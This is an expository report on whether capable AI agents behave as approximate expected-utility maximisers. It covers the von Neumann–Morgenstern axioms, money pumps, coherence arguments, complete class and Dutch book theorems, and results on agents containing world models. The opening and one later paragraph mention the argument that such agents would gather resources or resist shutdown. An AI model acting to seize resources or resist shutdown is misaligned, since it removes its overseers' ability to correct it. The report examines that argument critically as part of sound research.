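# Are capable AI agents approximate expected-utility maximisers?

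## The claim and the terms it uses

Expected-utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. An agent that follows it assigns each possible outcome a utility, which is a number for how good the outcome would be, and a probability under each option. It then picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Economists use the theory to model buyers and firms, and philosophers debate whether rational agents should follow it. Since the late 2000s, some AI safety researchers have also used it to predict how machines will behave. They claim that a capable artificial agent, meaning one that avoids needless losses and takes the gains open to it across many different problems, will behave at least approximately as if it maximised expected utility, whatever its builders intended. Much of the early argument that such agents would gather resources or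 resist shutdown started from this claim.

### Preference, probability and utility

In this report, an agent prefers one option to another if it would choose that option when it could have either. Bales (2023) uses this behavioural definition in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* because he wants to predict what AI systems do and takes no view on their mental states. The usual symbols are A ≻ B for "prefers A to B", A ~ B for "is indifferent between them", and A ≽ B for "likes A at least as much as B".

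A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, the probabilities adding up to 1. No tickets need be involved. Suppose a traveller has a train to catch. A taxi will certainly get her there but costs a good deal; the bus is cheap but makes her miss the train one time in five. Say that catching the train cheaply has utility 10 for her, catching it by taxi has utility 7, and missing it has utility 0. To get the expected utility of an option, multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up:

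EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The bus has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 and the taxi has 7, so she takes the bus. If roadworks raise the chance of missing the train to 0.4, the expected utility of the bus falls to 6 and she takes the taxi.

The 7 describes her choices between lotteries, not a price or an amount of pleasure. To find it, we set the best outcome at 10 and the worst at 0, then vary the reliability of the bus until she no longer cares which she takes. If that happens when the bus has a 70% chance of arriving in time, the taxi ride has utility 7. The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, so if we double every utility and add 5, the bus still wins, 21 to 19. If we take square roots instead, the three outcomes stay in the same order, but the taxi wins, about 2.65 to 2.53. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*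 (2022) compares utility to temperature: Celsius and Fahrenheit differ only in their zero and in the size of a degree.

The traveller example supplied the probabilities, but in most decisions an agent has only its own degrees of belief, which makes its utilities hard for an observer to infer. A person who takes the taxi may think the bus unreliable, or may think it quite reliable but dread missing the train. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) makes the general point that an observer can't infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour without knowing its beliefs, or its beliefs without knowing what it values. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem avoids this problem by deriving a probability function and a utility function together from preferences over a very rich set of acts.

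### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked with the simpler case in which the probabilities are known. In 1944 they identified conditions on an agent's preferences under which some utility function reproduces all of them. Write pL + (1−p)N for the lottery that yields L with probability p and N otherwise. The four axioms, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, are these:

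- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. For all L and M, L ≽ M or M ≽ L. (If both hold, it is indifferent.)
- Transitivity: its comparisons line up in a single order. If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: some mixture of a better and a worse lottery is exactly as good as one in between. If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, there is a probability p such that M ~ pL + (1−p)N.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them alone. For every N and every p above 0 (up to 1), L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1−p)N ≽ pM + (1−p)N.

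The theorem is that if an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function u such that L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). This function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit. Conversely, preferences that follow expected utility satisfy the axioms.

When there are finitely many outcomes, the proof follows the same steps as the taxi example. Let b be the best outcome and w the worst. By continuity, each outcome x has a probability u(x) such that the agent is indifferent between getting x for sure and a gamble that gives b with probability u(x) and w otherwise. By independence, we can replace every outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble without changing how the agent ranks the lottery. The only possible outcomes are then b and w, and the total chance of b is p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ), where pᵢ is the lottery's original probability of xᵢ. The agent prefers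 a higher chance of b, so it ranks lotteries by this sum, which is their expected utility.

The axioms have real content, and people break them. Take Independence and the puzzle that Maurice Allais devised, in the version that Schwarz gives in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. An urn holds 80 red balls, 19 green and 1 blue. Option A pays £1,000 on green or blue; option B pays £1,200 on green only. Options C and D are the same two bets with an extra £1,000 on red. Many people choose B over A, since both are long shots and B pays more, and then choose C over D, since C is £1,000 for certain. But the pairs differ only in what happens on red, where both members of a pair pay the same. To choose B over A, an expected-utility maximiser would need

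0.19 u(£1,200) + 0.01 u(£0) > 0.20 u(£1,000)

and to choose C over D it would need the reverse. No assignment of utilities to these sums of money gives both.

The axioms and the conclusion don't involve trade, money pumps or any other loss. The theorem connects two descriptions of the same preferences, but doesn't explain why an agent should have preferences with that structure. Writers on AI sometimes overlook this, partly because of the vocabulary. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, introduces the result as a classical "coherence theorem", though he then gives selection against exploitable agents as a further reason to expect real agents to fit it.

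### Representation, mechanism and goal

"The agent maximises expected utility" can mean at least three things, and a good deal of the disagreement comes from sliding between them.

The weakest version of the claim, about representation, is that some probability function and some utility function together reproduce the agent's choices. A stronger version, about mechanism, is that the agent contains something like these two functions, calculates expected utilities and acts on the result. A third version, about goals, is that the agent pursues some fairly simple end in the world, such as winning chess games or making money, and keeps pursuing it when circumstances change.

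Either the representation claim or the mechanism claim can be true of an agent without the other. A chess program that looks up its moves in a table copied from a stronger program may choose as a maximiser would without calculating anything. A program that calculates expected utilities with faulty arithmetic has the mechanism, but its choices may not fit any sensible pair of probability and utility functions. Bales examines only the representation claim, and argues that the usual case for it fails. He sets mechanism aside because he thinks prediction does not depend on what goes on inside the agent. That seems right as long as the representation covers the situations one wants to predict. But if one has fitted a utility function to past choices and hopes it will hold for new ones, the mechanism may be the best evidence of whether it will.

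Decision theorists had this disagreement long before anyone applied it to AI. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, contrasts a mentalistic reading, on which utilities and degrees of belief are psychologically real, with a behaviouristic one, on which they merely represent preferences. Philosophers mostly hold the mentalistic view. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues that they should side with economists who interpret preference behaviouristically, even if they want to explain choices psychologically.

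An agent can maximise expected utility without being goal-directed, which Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes as "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely". For example, an agent that always takes whichever option is labelled "A" is a perfect expected-utility maximiser if that act has utility 1 and every other act has utility 0, but it doesn't favour any outcome in the world. Even a representation that does involve outcomes may be a bad one. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), a paper on testing language models against the axioms, notes that the prior and the utility function of a fully consistent model "could be terrible". The training process is not a reliable guide to an agent's goal either. Levine points out that when developers train an agent by reinforcement, scoring its actions with a numerical reward,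 the agent often does not pursue that reward as its goal after deployment.

There is no settled way to tell whether a system has a goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds problems both with judging by behaviour and with looking for goals in a model's internal activity, and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem establishes representation but neither of the other two, whether or not that conclusion is right.

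### A money pump

The usual explanation for why an agent should satisfy the theorem's axioms is that agents that break them lose things they want. In the simplest case, an agent's preferences form a cycle. It prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each time strongly enough to pay $1 for the item it prefers. Suppose it starts with A. A trader offers C in exchange for A and $1, and the agent accepts. It then accepts B for C and another $1, and finally A for B and another $1. It now holds A again and has lost $3.

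No utility function fits these preferences, since u(A) would have to be greater than u(B), u(B) greater than u(C), and u(C) greater than u(A). The agent has also followed a dominated strategy, which is one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. It could have refused every trade and kept both A and the $3.

This pump only works on an agent that looks at one trade at a time, which is a well-known flaw. An agent that knows the whole schedule can see that it would accept the last trade, so accepting the second would leave it with A and less money. It prefers C to A, so it makes the first swap, refuses the second, and keeps C.

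Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, repairs the pump by putting the payment first. The agent again holds A and knows which offers are coming. The trader first offers to end the dealing at once, with the agent keeping A but paying $1. If the agent declines, it may swap A for B, which also ends the dealing, and if it declines that too, it may swap A for C. The agent reasons backwards from the last offer, where it would take C over A. At the offer of B it is therefore choosing between B and C, and it would take B. That makes the opening choice one between B and A minus a dollar, and since the agent prefers A to B by more than a dollar, it pays. Its foresight leads it to pay, even though it would have kept A for nothing by declining all three offers.

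The cycle is only one way to violate Transitivity. An agent might also be indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, but still prefer A to C. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, stresses that the classic pump does not apply to such cases. He describes an extension by Gustafsson that does. It replaces the three items with three lotteries, but needs an additional principle about dominance among lotteries.

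### The coherence argument

Steve Omohundro sketched the argument from losses to expected utility for AI in the late 2000s, and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it in essays such as Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. In its simplest form it runs:

1. If no utility function represents an agent's preferences, those preferences violate at least one of the four axioms.
2. An agent whose preferences violate an axiom will follow a dominated strategy in some possible situation.
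3. Sufficiently capable agents do not follow dominated strategies.
4. Therefore some utility function represents the preferences of any sufficiently capable agent, and it behaves as if it maximised expected utility.

Premise 1 is the theorem. Premise 2 generalises from the money pump and needs a separate argument for each axiom. Premise 3 is a prediction about technology. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) presents a variant about how agents appear to humans. If humans could spot an exploitable inconsistency in an agent much smarter than they are, the agent could spot it too, so such agents should at least appear coherent to humans. Shah doubts that this shows much about the agents' goals.

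Taken strictly, the argument asks too much. Premise 2 yields a loss in some possible situation, perhaps one that nobody will ever arrange, so premise 3 has to exclude losses in every possible situation. There is also a computational obstacle. Bales reports work suggesting that exact expected-utility maximisation is intractable once an agent describes the world finely enough, and that this holds even for an agent that only acts as if it maximised. So the version worth defending is approximate:

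1. A capable agent loses little and misses few gains over the many different problems it faces.
2. An agent whose choices lay far from those of every expected-utility maximiser would lose a lot, or miss many gains, over the same problems.
3. Therefore the choices of a capable agent lie close to those of some expected-utility maximiser.

How close an agent is to a maximiser depends on the measure. One could count the choices on which they differ, or add up the utility that the agent forgoes. An agent that picks at random between near-equal options often differs from the maximiser but forgoes almost no utility. An agent that errs once in a thousand choices may forgo nearly all of it if that choice was the important one. Bales accepts a weaker conclusion than the one above. He allows that pressure to be competent will push AI systems towards approximating unexploitable agents, especially in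 situations that they are likely to meet and where exploitation is a serious risk, but he doesn't claim that the approximation will be good.

Some critics of the argument hold that its conclusion is empty, because any behaviour fits some utility function. Others deny that an agent must satisfy all four axioms to avoid sure losses. They mostly dispute the need for Completeness, arguing that an agent can have preferential gaps, which are pairs of options between which it has no preference even after one of them improves slightly, and still never accept a sure loss. It is also an open question how closely an agent that slightly violates the axioms approximates a maximiser, whether real systems become more coherent as they become more capable, and whether any of this bears on whether agents seek power, accept shutdown or keep their goals.

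## The case that capable agents approximate expected-utility maximisers

The approximate version of the coherence argument assumes that an agent whose behaviour is far from that of any expected-utility maximiser would lose a lot over the problems it faces. An example of a money pump doesn't establish this, because the agent may never encounter one. Defenders of the premise add that inconsistency causes losses even when nobody is trying to exploit it, and that an agent with many problems to solve will waste something unless it judges them all by the same standard. The second point has some simple mathematics behind it and provides most of the support for the premise.

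### Self-improvement and optimisation

In a 2007 talk on his website (Self-Aware Systems, 2007), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argues that if a machine can change its own design, it hardly matters whether engineers first build it from neural networks, evolutionary algorithms or theorem provers. He expects the machine to try to remove its own irrationalities and vulnerabilities, meaning places where it is open to loss or even death. Each repair would bring it nearer to the rational agent of economic theory, so machines with very different origins would end up in the same small class. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) traces the design they converge on to von Neumann's work on microeconomics. The better-known sequel, *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008), is worded a little more cautiously and predicts that such systems will strive to "approximate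 rational economic behavior".

In one of his examples, a passenger prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, so she keeps paying for taxis that take her round in a circle. The drivers charge the ordinary fare and know nothing about her preferences, so this money pump doesn't need a cunning trader.

Omohundro's argument relies on self-modification, whereas most present systems get their behaviour from training. In Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, Yudkowsky extends it to any sufficiently strong and general optimisation. Programmers who find their system spending money on circular taxi rides will change it. A reinforcement learner that gives up reward to throw a switch and again to throw it back will earn less than one that leaves the switch alone. The argument doesn't require anyone to care about utility theory, only that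 a person or training process responds to the loss. How strong and general this pressure is on real systems is an empirical question.

Yudkowsky doesn't expect perfect coherence, because no agent with limited computing power can achieve it. Suppose A is a mathematical theorem and B is a lemma that helps to prove it. An agent asked for the probability of A alone might say 40%. Asked a moment later about A and B together, it might notice how B helps to prove A and say 60%. These answers are incoherent, because a conjunction can't be more probable than one of its parts, and the agent received no new outside evidence between them. More thinking time would remove this inconsistency, but there will always be others like it.

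He therefore concludes that humans will not be able to "specifically predict in advance any large coherence violation" in a sufficiently optimised agent. If a violation is simple enough for a human to predict, the agent can predict it too, and if it is large enough to deserve a human's attention, it does enough damage that the agent would benefit from removing it.

This claim is weaker than the essay's title may suggest. A beginner can't predict which mistake a grandmaster will make, yet a chess program reviewing the game afterwards may find several. Similarly, an agent could have many incoherences that we couldn't have identified beforehand. Yudkowsky further assumes that if we can't predict any particular violation, we should reason about the agent as if it were coherent, though he grants that this step could fail. The assumption seems a sensible default for predicting what the agent will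 do next, but it doesn't limit how far the agent could be from a maximiser.

He lists other loopholes too. An incoherence might do the agent no harm, so that fixing it wouldn't justify using even a little computing power. A training process might reliably fail to remove one kind of mistake, which would persist if the agent also tolerated it. Developers might get a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on an enormous amount of hardware, and then prevent it from altering itself. And some undiscovered alternative to probability theory and decision theory might work better than either. He therefore advises against any safety plan that would fail catastrophically if advanced agents turned out not to be coherent.

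### A common exchange rate

Yudkowsky's other essay, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, tries to show where the numbers come from. In its example, a hospital administrator called Robert has a budget of $100 million and wants to save as many lives as he can. He counts every life equally and doesn't care about money for its own sake. Suppose he approves an operation that costs $500,000 and saves one life, and turns down equipment that would save lives at $100,000 each. Together these decisions are wasteful, even if each might look reasonable alone, because he could cancel the operation, spend the $500,000 on the equipment and save five people instead of one.

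To rule out every such swap, Robert has to accept the options that cost less than some price per life and reject those that cost more. His decisions will fit a price even if he has never thought of one, or finds the idea repugnant. More than one price may fit. If he takes everything below $500,000 per life and refuses everything above $600,000, and no option falls in between, $510,000 and $590,000 describe him equally well. The rule also fails for very large options, as Arbital points out. A scheme that saves 100,000 lives for $200 million costs only $2,000 per life, but Robert can't afford it.

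Robert has only one aim, but an agent with several needs consistent rates of exchange between them. Alice, for example, starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples and gained nothing. This is a mistake however much she likes oranges, as long as she has some use for apples.

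Carlsmith (2022), in *On expected utility*, notes that someone may trade at different rates depending on how many apples and oranges she already has, without losing anything. But she can lose if she applies two rates at once. If an apple is worth two oranges to her at one stall and five at the next, she may sell an apple for three oranges at the first and buy it back for four at the second, leaving her one orange short. Carlsmith also cautions that consistent rates at the margin don't amount to a well-behaved utility function over everything.

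The argument gets its force from repetition. Consider an agent that must choose among three options, each of which yields some of two goods:

(0, 10)  (4, 4)  (10, 0)

Taking the middle option once is not a mistake, because neither of the others dominates it by giving more of both goods. But no fixed exchange rate between the goods would lead an agent to choose it. If the first good has weight w, between 0 and 1, and the second has weight 1 − w, the options score 10(1 − w), 4 and 10w. One of the outer options always scores at least 5, which is more than the middle option's 4.

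If the agent faces the same choice ten times and always takes the middle option, (4, 4), it ends with (40, 40). Alternating between the outer options would give it (50, 50), which is more of both. Always taking (4, 4) is therefore a dominated strategy over the ten problems, though no single choice was a mistake. A preference for balance doesn't justify it, because (50, 50) is as balanced as (40, 40).

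The example also gives "approximately" a definite meaning. Whenever an agent takes the middle option twice, it gets (8, 8), but taking each outer option once would have given it (10, 10). So an agent that wastes nothing takes the middle option at most once, which means it departs from the fixed weights at most once, even over a thousand choices. It can take the middle option once without waste. Over eleven choices, for example, five of each outer option and one middle option give (54, 54), and no other combination gives more of both goods.

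The choices need not be identical. For any given weights, the best possible total over many different problems is the sum of the best options in each. An agent whose total is nearly the best must therefore choose a nearly best option in almost every problem, judged by the same weights. The Shapley–Folkman theorem, a result in geometry that economists use, gives the general version. If the number of goods is fixed and the options stay within a certain size, an agent with an undominated total falls short of the best weighted total by at most a constant that doesn't grow with the number of problems, so the average shortfall per problem shrinks towards zero as the number of problems grows.

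This argument assumes that gains add up across problems, which is sometimes false. Suppose a caterer serves ten weddings, and the two goods are food and drink. Serving only food at five weddings and only drink at the other five is far worse than serving modest but complete meals at all ten. The caterer cares about how many guests have a proper meal, and that number does add up across weddings. Describing the goods differently can therefore often fix the argument, but we have to know what the agent cares about before choosing the description. The argument also applies much less strongly to an agent that faces only a few large decisions than to one that faces thousands of small ones.

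### From exchange rates to probabilities

So far the agent has known what it would get, but the pairs can also represent uncertainty. Suppose the first number is the agent's utility if it rains tomorrow and the second is its utility if it stays dry. The weights on the two numbers then act as probabilities. This is the idea behind the complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s. Yudkowsky calls the theorem the real argument for expected utility and says his own examples are only intuitive pointers to theorems of this type.

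Carlsmith gives an informal version in which everything is finite. In each possible world, the agent makes some observation before it acts. A policy is a rule for what to do after each observation, and it may include tossing a coin. The utility of every action in every world is given, so each policy has a list of average utilities, one for each world. One policy dominates another if it does better in at least one world and worse in none. The theorem is that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility under some assignment of probabilities that gives every world a positive probability.

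In Carlsmith's example, a farmer values apples at one unit each and carrots at nothing. In the normal world, planting apples yields ten apples. In the weird world, planting apples yields carrots and planting carrots yields five apples. The farmer can't tell the worlds apart. With the normal world first, planting apples corresponds to the point (10, 0), planting carrots to (0, 5), and doing nothing to (0, 0). By tossing coins of various biases the farmer can reach any point on the line between (10, 0) and (0, 5), and none of these dominates another. Along that line,

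(normal) + 2 × (weird) = 10

Dividing by 3 gives probabilities of 1/3 for the normal world and 2/3 for the weird one. With these probabilities, every policy on the line has an expected utility of 10/3, and doing nothing has 0. An undominated farmer therefore acts like someone with these probabilities.

The general proof follows the same picture. Take an undominated policy and mark its point. The improvements on it would all lie in the region that is at least as high in every coordinate and higher in one, and the agent can't reach any of them. The set of points it can reach is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line between any two of its points, because the agent can randomise between policies. Two convex regions that don't overlap have a flat boundary between them, here one that passes through the marked point. Such a boundary has an equation of the form

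a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ = c

None of the coefficients is negative, because the region of improvements extends upwards without limit in every coordinate. Dividing them by their sum makes them add up to 1, so the left-hand side becomes an expected utility, and no available policy has a higher one than the policy we started with. In the finite case, we can also choose coefficients that are all positive.

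The same weights have to apply to every observation, just as the same exchange rate had to apply to every purchase. After each observation, the policy must pick the action that does best across the worlds in which the agent would have seen it, using the original weights. Rescaling the weights on those worlds to add up to 1 gives the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives. So an undominated policy looks like that of an agent who started with some beliefs and updated them correctly.

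The theorem assumes that the agent already has a numerical utility for every action in every world, so it can already compare any two outcomes. It also assumes that the agent values a policy that randomises at the average of the utilities it might get. Suppose the three options from before are now bets. The first is worth 10 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry, the second is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry, and the third is worth 4 either way. The theorem rules out the safe 4 even in a single choice, because a coin toss between the other two is worth 5 on average whatever the weather. An agent that disliked risk, and didn't value an even chance of 10 or 0 at 5, would not accept that it had lost anything by taking the 4. Carlsmith admits that the theorem is really about not throwing away expected utility, so it doesn't derive expected utility from more basic assumptions.

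Yudkowsky has a separate argument for this averaging, which turns the Allais pattern of choices into a loss. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, yet prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with both chances of winning halved, which a coin toss can do. In his example, a switch starts at A before a coin is tossed. On heads the agent gets nothing. On tails it gets $1 million if the switch is at A, or a 90% chance of $5 million if it is at B. Before the toss, an agent with these preferences prefers the 45% chance of $5 million to the 50% chance of $1 million, so it pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, it faces the first pair and pays another penny to move the switch back. It loses one penny on heads and two on tails, and would have lost nothing by leaving the switch at A. An agent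 that expected the second offer might decline the first, so the example makes Independence more attractive but doesn't show that every agent needs it.

Carlsmith also warns against reading the theorem as an instruction to maximise expected utility using one's actual probabilities. A farmer who is 99% sure of living in the normal world should plant apples, for an expected 9.9 units. If she plants carrots instead, she can expect only 0.05, but her policy is still undominated because no other policy does as well in the weird world. Under the theorem, she simply counts as someone with different beliefs. The theorem also excludes fewer policies as the list of worlds grows. Carlsmith takes from Katja Grace the example of a person who stabs a pencil into their own eye. Even this policy is undominated if the list includes a world where watching gods reward it above everything else. As a prediction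 about machines, the theorem has most content when the list of worlds is fairly short and is set independently of the agent's behaviour.

### Prices for bets

The Dutch book argument derives the rules of probability from prices, without a list of utilities. Suppose an agent names, for each event, a price at which it would be equally happy to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. In Carlsmith's example, the agent prices a ticket on one presidential candidate at 30 cents, a ticket on a rival at 30 cents, and a ticket on "one or other of them wins" at 70 cents. A bookmaker sells it the last ticket for 70 cents and buys the first two from it for 60 cents in all. If either candidate wins, the agent collects $1 on the ticket it bought and pays out $1 on one of the tickets it sold. If neither wins, nobody pays anything. The agent therefore loses 10 cents whatever happens, and could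 have ruled out a sure loss like this only by pricing the third ticket at the sum of the other two.

A longer version covers conditional probability. Suppose the agent will buy or sell three kinds of ticket, each paying $1 if it wins. It prices a ticket on rain at 60 cents, a ticket on a match being cancelled at 70 cents (refunded if it stays dry), and a ticket on both rain and cancellation at 20 cents. The first two prices imply a price of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 dollars for the third, so 20 cents is too low. The bookmaker sells the agent ten of each of the first two tickets and buys ten of the third. The agent then loses $4 if it stays dry and $1 if it rains, whether or not the match is cancelled.

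Such a price is an exchange rate between guaranteed money and money paid only in some states of the world, so an agent that can be Dutch-booked is again trading at two rates at once. One objection is that real bookmakers don't buy and sell at the same price, and another is that a sensible agent would be wary of anyone eager to bet against it. Carlsmith mainly worries that the argument uses money as a stand-in for utility, which someone who hasn't yet accepted expected utility has no reason to allow.

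He thinks one can get further with ordinary goods. Suppose the agent trades four kinds of ticket, each redeemable for either apples or oranges, and only if it rains or only if it's sunny. The argument about Alice then applies to all four, and an agent that wastes nothing will act as if it gave each ticket a consistent weight at the margin. But the weights alone don't separate belief from value. A weight of 6 for apples in the rain could mean a 60% chance of rain and a value of 10 per apple, or a 30% chance and a value of 20. The same ambiguity arises in the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, where utilities attach to propositions.

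### Agents that steer towards a final state

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) uses no trades or bets. Its agent moves from state to state in a fixed number of steps. At each step it takes an action that may depend on the time and its current state, and the state and action together determine the next state. Only the final state has value.

Suppose a robot in a three-room building can move to any room each hour, and all that matters is which room it is in at midnight. Its policy is always to stay where it is. When it starts in room 1, it could go to room 2 but doesn't, so if the policy is optimal, room 1 must be at least as good as room 2. It also stays when it starts in room 2, so room 2 must be at least as good as room 1. The same holds for the other pairs. The policy is therefore optimal only if all three rooms are equally valuable, in which case every policy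 is optimal and the robot has no reason to aim for one room over another.

If a robot goes from room 1 to room 3 but stays put in rooms 2 and 3, its behaviour implies that rooms 2 and 3 are equally good, but room 1 can be worse. This policy makes sense for a robot that aims not to be in room 1 at midnight.

The theorem generalises the two cases. An agent shows an inconsistent revealed preference between two final states if it sometimes steers to the first when it could have reached the second, and sometimes does the opposite. An optimal agent can do this only if the two states have equal value. So if an optimal agent is inconsistent between X and Y and between Y and Z, all three must have equal value. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the policies which are optimal only when every final state has the same value are exactly those whose inconsistencies connect all the final states in this way.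 They prove this by working backwards from the final states, giving each earlier state the value of the best final state the agent can reach from it.

The theorem rules out some policies because value depends only on the final state. If we could also reward the steps along the way, we could make any policy optimal by rewarding its moves heavily enough, including the policy of the robot that stays put. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that coherence does constrain agents that choose now to bring about something much later, but constrains agents that care about each moment as it comes very little.

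They also sketch an approximate version. If the robot that stays put is never more than one unit worse than the optimum, then the values of the rooms lie within one unit of each other. This tells us little unless the differences between outcomes are usually large compared with the agent's errors. They acknowledge that uncertainty is the bigger gap. Their proof fails if the agent doesn't know which state it is in, and the theorem doesn't provide probabilities. It also leaves open whether a capable agent cares about distant outcomes at all.

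### What competence implies about beliefs

The results so far assume an agent that wastes nothing. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead start from competence, which is easier to test, and assume no axioms of rationality. They ask whether an agent that can achieve a wide range of goals must have learned how its environment works.

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Every state can be reached from every other, and the probability that an action in a given state leads to a particular next state is fixed. The agent can always see which state it is in. It receives a goal and the history so far, and returns an action. A goal may be to reach some state, either eventually or at the next step, or to do several such things in order. The goal's depth is the number of items in the sequence. Goals may also offer alternatives.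 For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

An agent counts as competent up to depth n, with failure rate δ, if its chance of achieving any goal of depth n or less is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

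The extraction works by making the agent bet. Suppose we want to know how often a door opens when a robot pulls a certain lever. We give the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can press the red button first, then pull the lever 100 times and have the door open at most k times, or press the blue button first, then pull the lever 100 times and have the door open more than k times. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so its chance of success depends only on which button it presses. If the true chance of the door opening is 30%, the door is more likely to open more than k times when k is 29 or lower, and at most k times when k is 30 or higher. A perfectly competent robot therefore switches from blue to red at k = 30, which gives us an estimate of 30/100. By asking similar questions about every state and action, we can work out the full table of transition probabilities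 without looking inside the robot.

An imperfect agent may bet wrongly when the two sides are almost equally likely, since such errors cost it little. Its change of button tells us less, but still something. Where p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For p = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 101, the error is at most about 0.07. If the agent can handle goals a hundred times as deep, the bound falls to about 0.007. Even an agent that fails often must have an accurate model if it can handle deep enough goals. But for a rare event with a probability of 0.001, the same δ and a depth of 101 give an error bound of nearly 0.005, almost five times the probability, so the agent may not know how rare the event is. An agent that cares only about the next state may have learned nothing about the probabilities. A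 second theorem in the paper shows that an agent can be optimal at such goals while its choices reveal no information about them.

To see what happens when the assumption fails, the team trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. As the agents learned to handle deeper goals, this error shrank at about the rate in the formula.

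Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, explains why good average performance can be enough. Suppose one side of a bet wins 80% of the time. If an agent picks the wrong side with probability w, its success rate falls short of the best possible rate by a fraction 0.75w. A 5% shortfall therefore means w is below 7%. An agent that does well on average over many clear-cut bets must rarely pick the wrong side, though it need not do well on every goal. Nayebi's theorem also allows agents that sometimes act at random. So does the theorem of Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, provided the failure rate is below one half.

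Cifuentes extends the result to agents that can't see the true state of the world. Oddly, such an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has, because the goals refer to the true states. After the first bet it can act at random until the goal comes about, since there is no penalty for delay. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

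All these theorems concern agents that are good at the particular goals used to query them, such as betting on how many times a door will open, which few people would train a system to do. Richens and colleagues require competence at only a small set of such goals, and they expect that other sets of tasks would also work. But according to *World Models in Pieces* (2026), general agents are typically near-optimal only in certain places, such as bottlenecks that many plans pass through. Where an agent isn't competent, its behaviour fits more than one model of the environment, so an observer may recover a false model that still explains the behaviour.

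Within those limits, the theorem strongly supports the belief half of the expected-utility description. Savage's theorem can attach beliefs to an agent that acts purely at random, and those beliefs may have nothing to do with the world. Richens and colleagues recover probabilities that are approximately true, and show that a sufficiently competent agent's policy must contain this information. They don't claim that the agent consults its model when it plans.

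The result does not similarly support the utility half of the claim, because the experimenter supplies the goals. The robot bets on the door because someone gave it that goal, and it would pursue a different one just as well. Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older procedures. Planning finds a policy from an environment and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from an environment and a policy, and their procedure infers the environment from a policy and a goal. A system that could achieve any goal it was given would have to know a great deal about the world, but it would not need any goal of its own.

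## Utility over propositions in the Jeffrey–Bolker framework

Most arguments for expected utility separate the agent from its surroundings. The agent has a list of possible actions, the world has a list of possible states, and the action and the state together determine the outcome. This suits a gambler, but an agent may also be one of the things it reasons about. A computer warms the room while it works out what to do, and a person planning next month has to guess whether she will keep to her plan. In the 1960s the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a version of expected-utility theory that doesn't need this separation. It makes fewer demands than Savage's theory on how an agent divides up the world, but it determines the agent's beliefs less precisely.

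### Savage's states, consequences and acts

Savage's theory distinguishes states, which are features of the world that the agent can't control, from consequences, which are whatever the agent cares about. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. If an agent's preferences over acts satisfy his axioms, there is exactly one probability function over states, and a utility function over consequences, such that the agent prefers whichever act has the higher expected utility.

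To derive these numbers, Savage needs preferences over every function from states to consequences, including acts that nobody could perform. In his example, John is finishing an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, throw it away, or break it into a saucer first to check. Over the two states (good egg, rotten egg), these three acts have six different consequences, from a six-egg omelet to no omelet and five wasted eggs. John therefore has to rank all 6² = 36 functions from the two states to the six consequences. One of them gives him a six-egg omelet whether or not the sixth egg is rotten.

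Savage assumes that for every consequence, some act produces it in every state. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, compare this to asking a passenger whose flight has been cancelled how good it would be, in that state, to arrive by plane on time. They remove part of the problem by showing that two such constant acts are enough if we want utilities only for acts with finitely many consequences, provided the agent isn't indifferent between the two.

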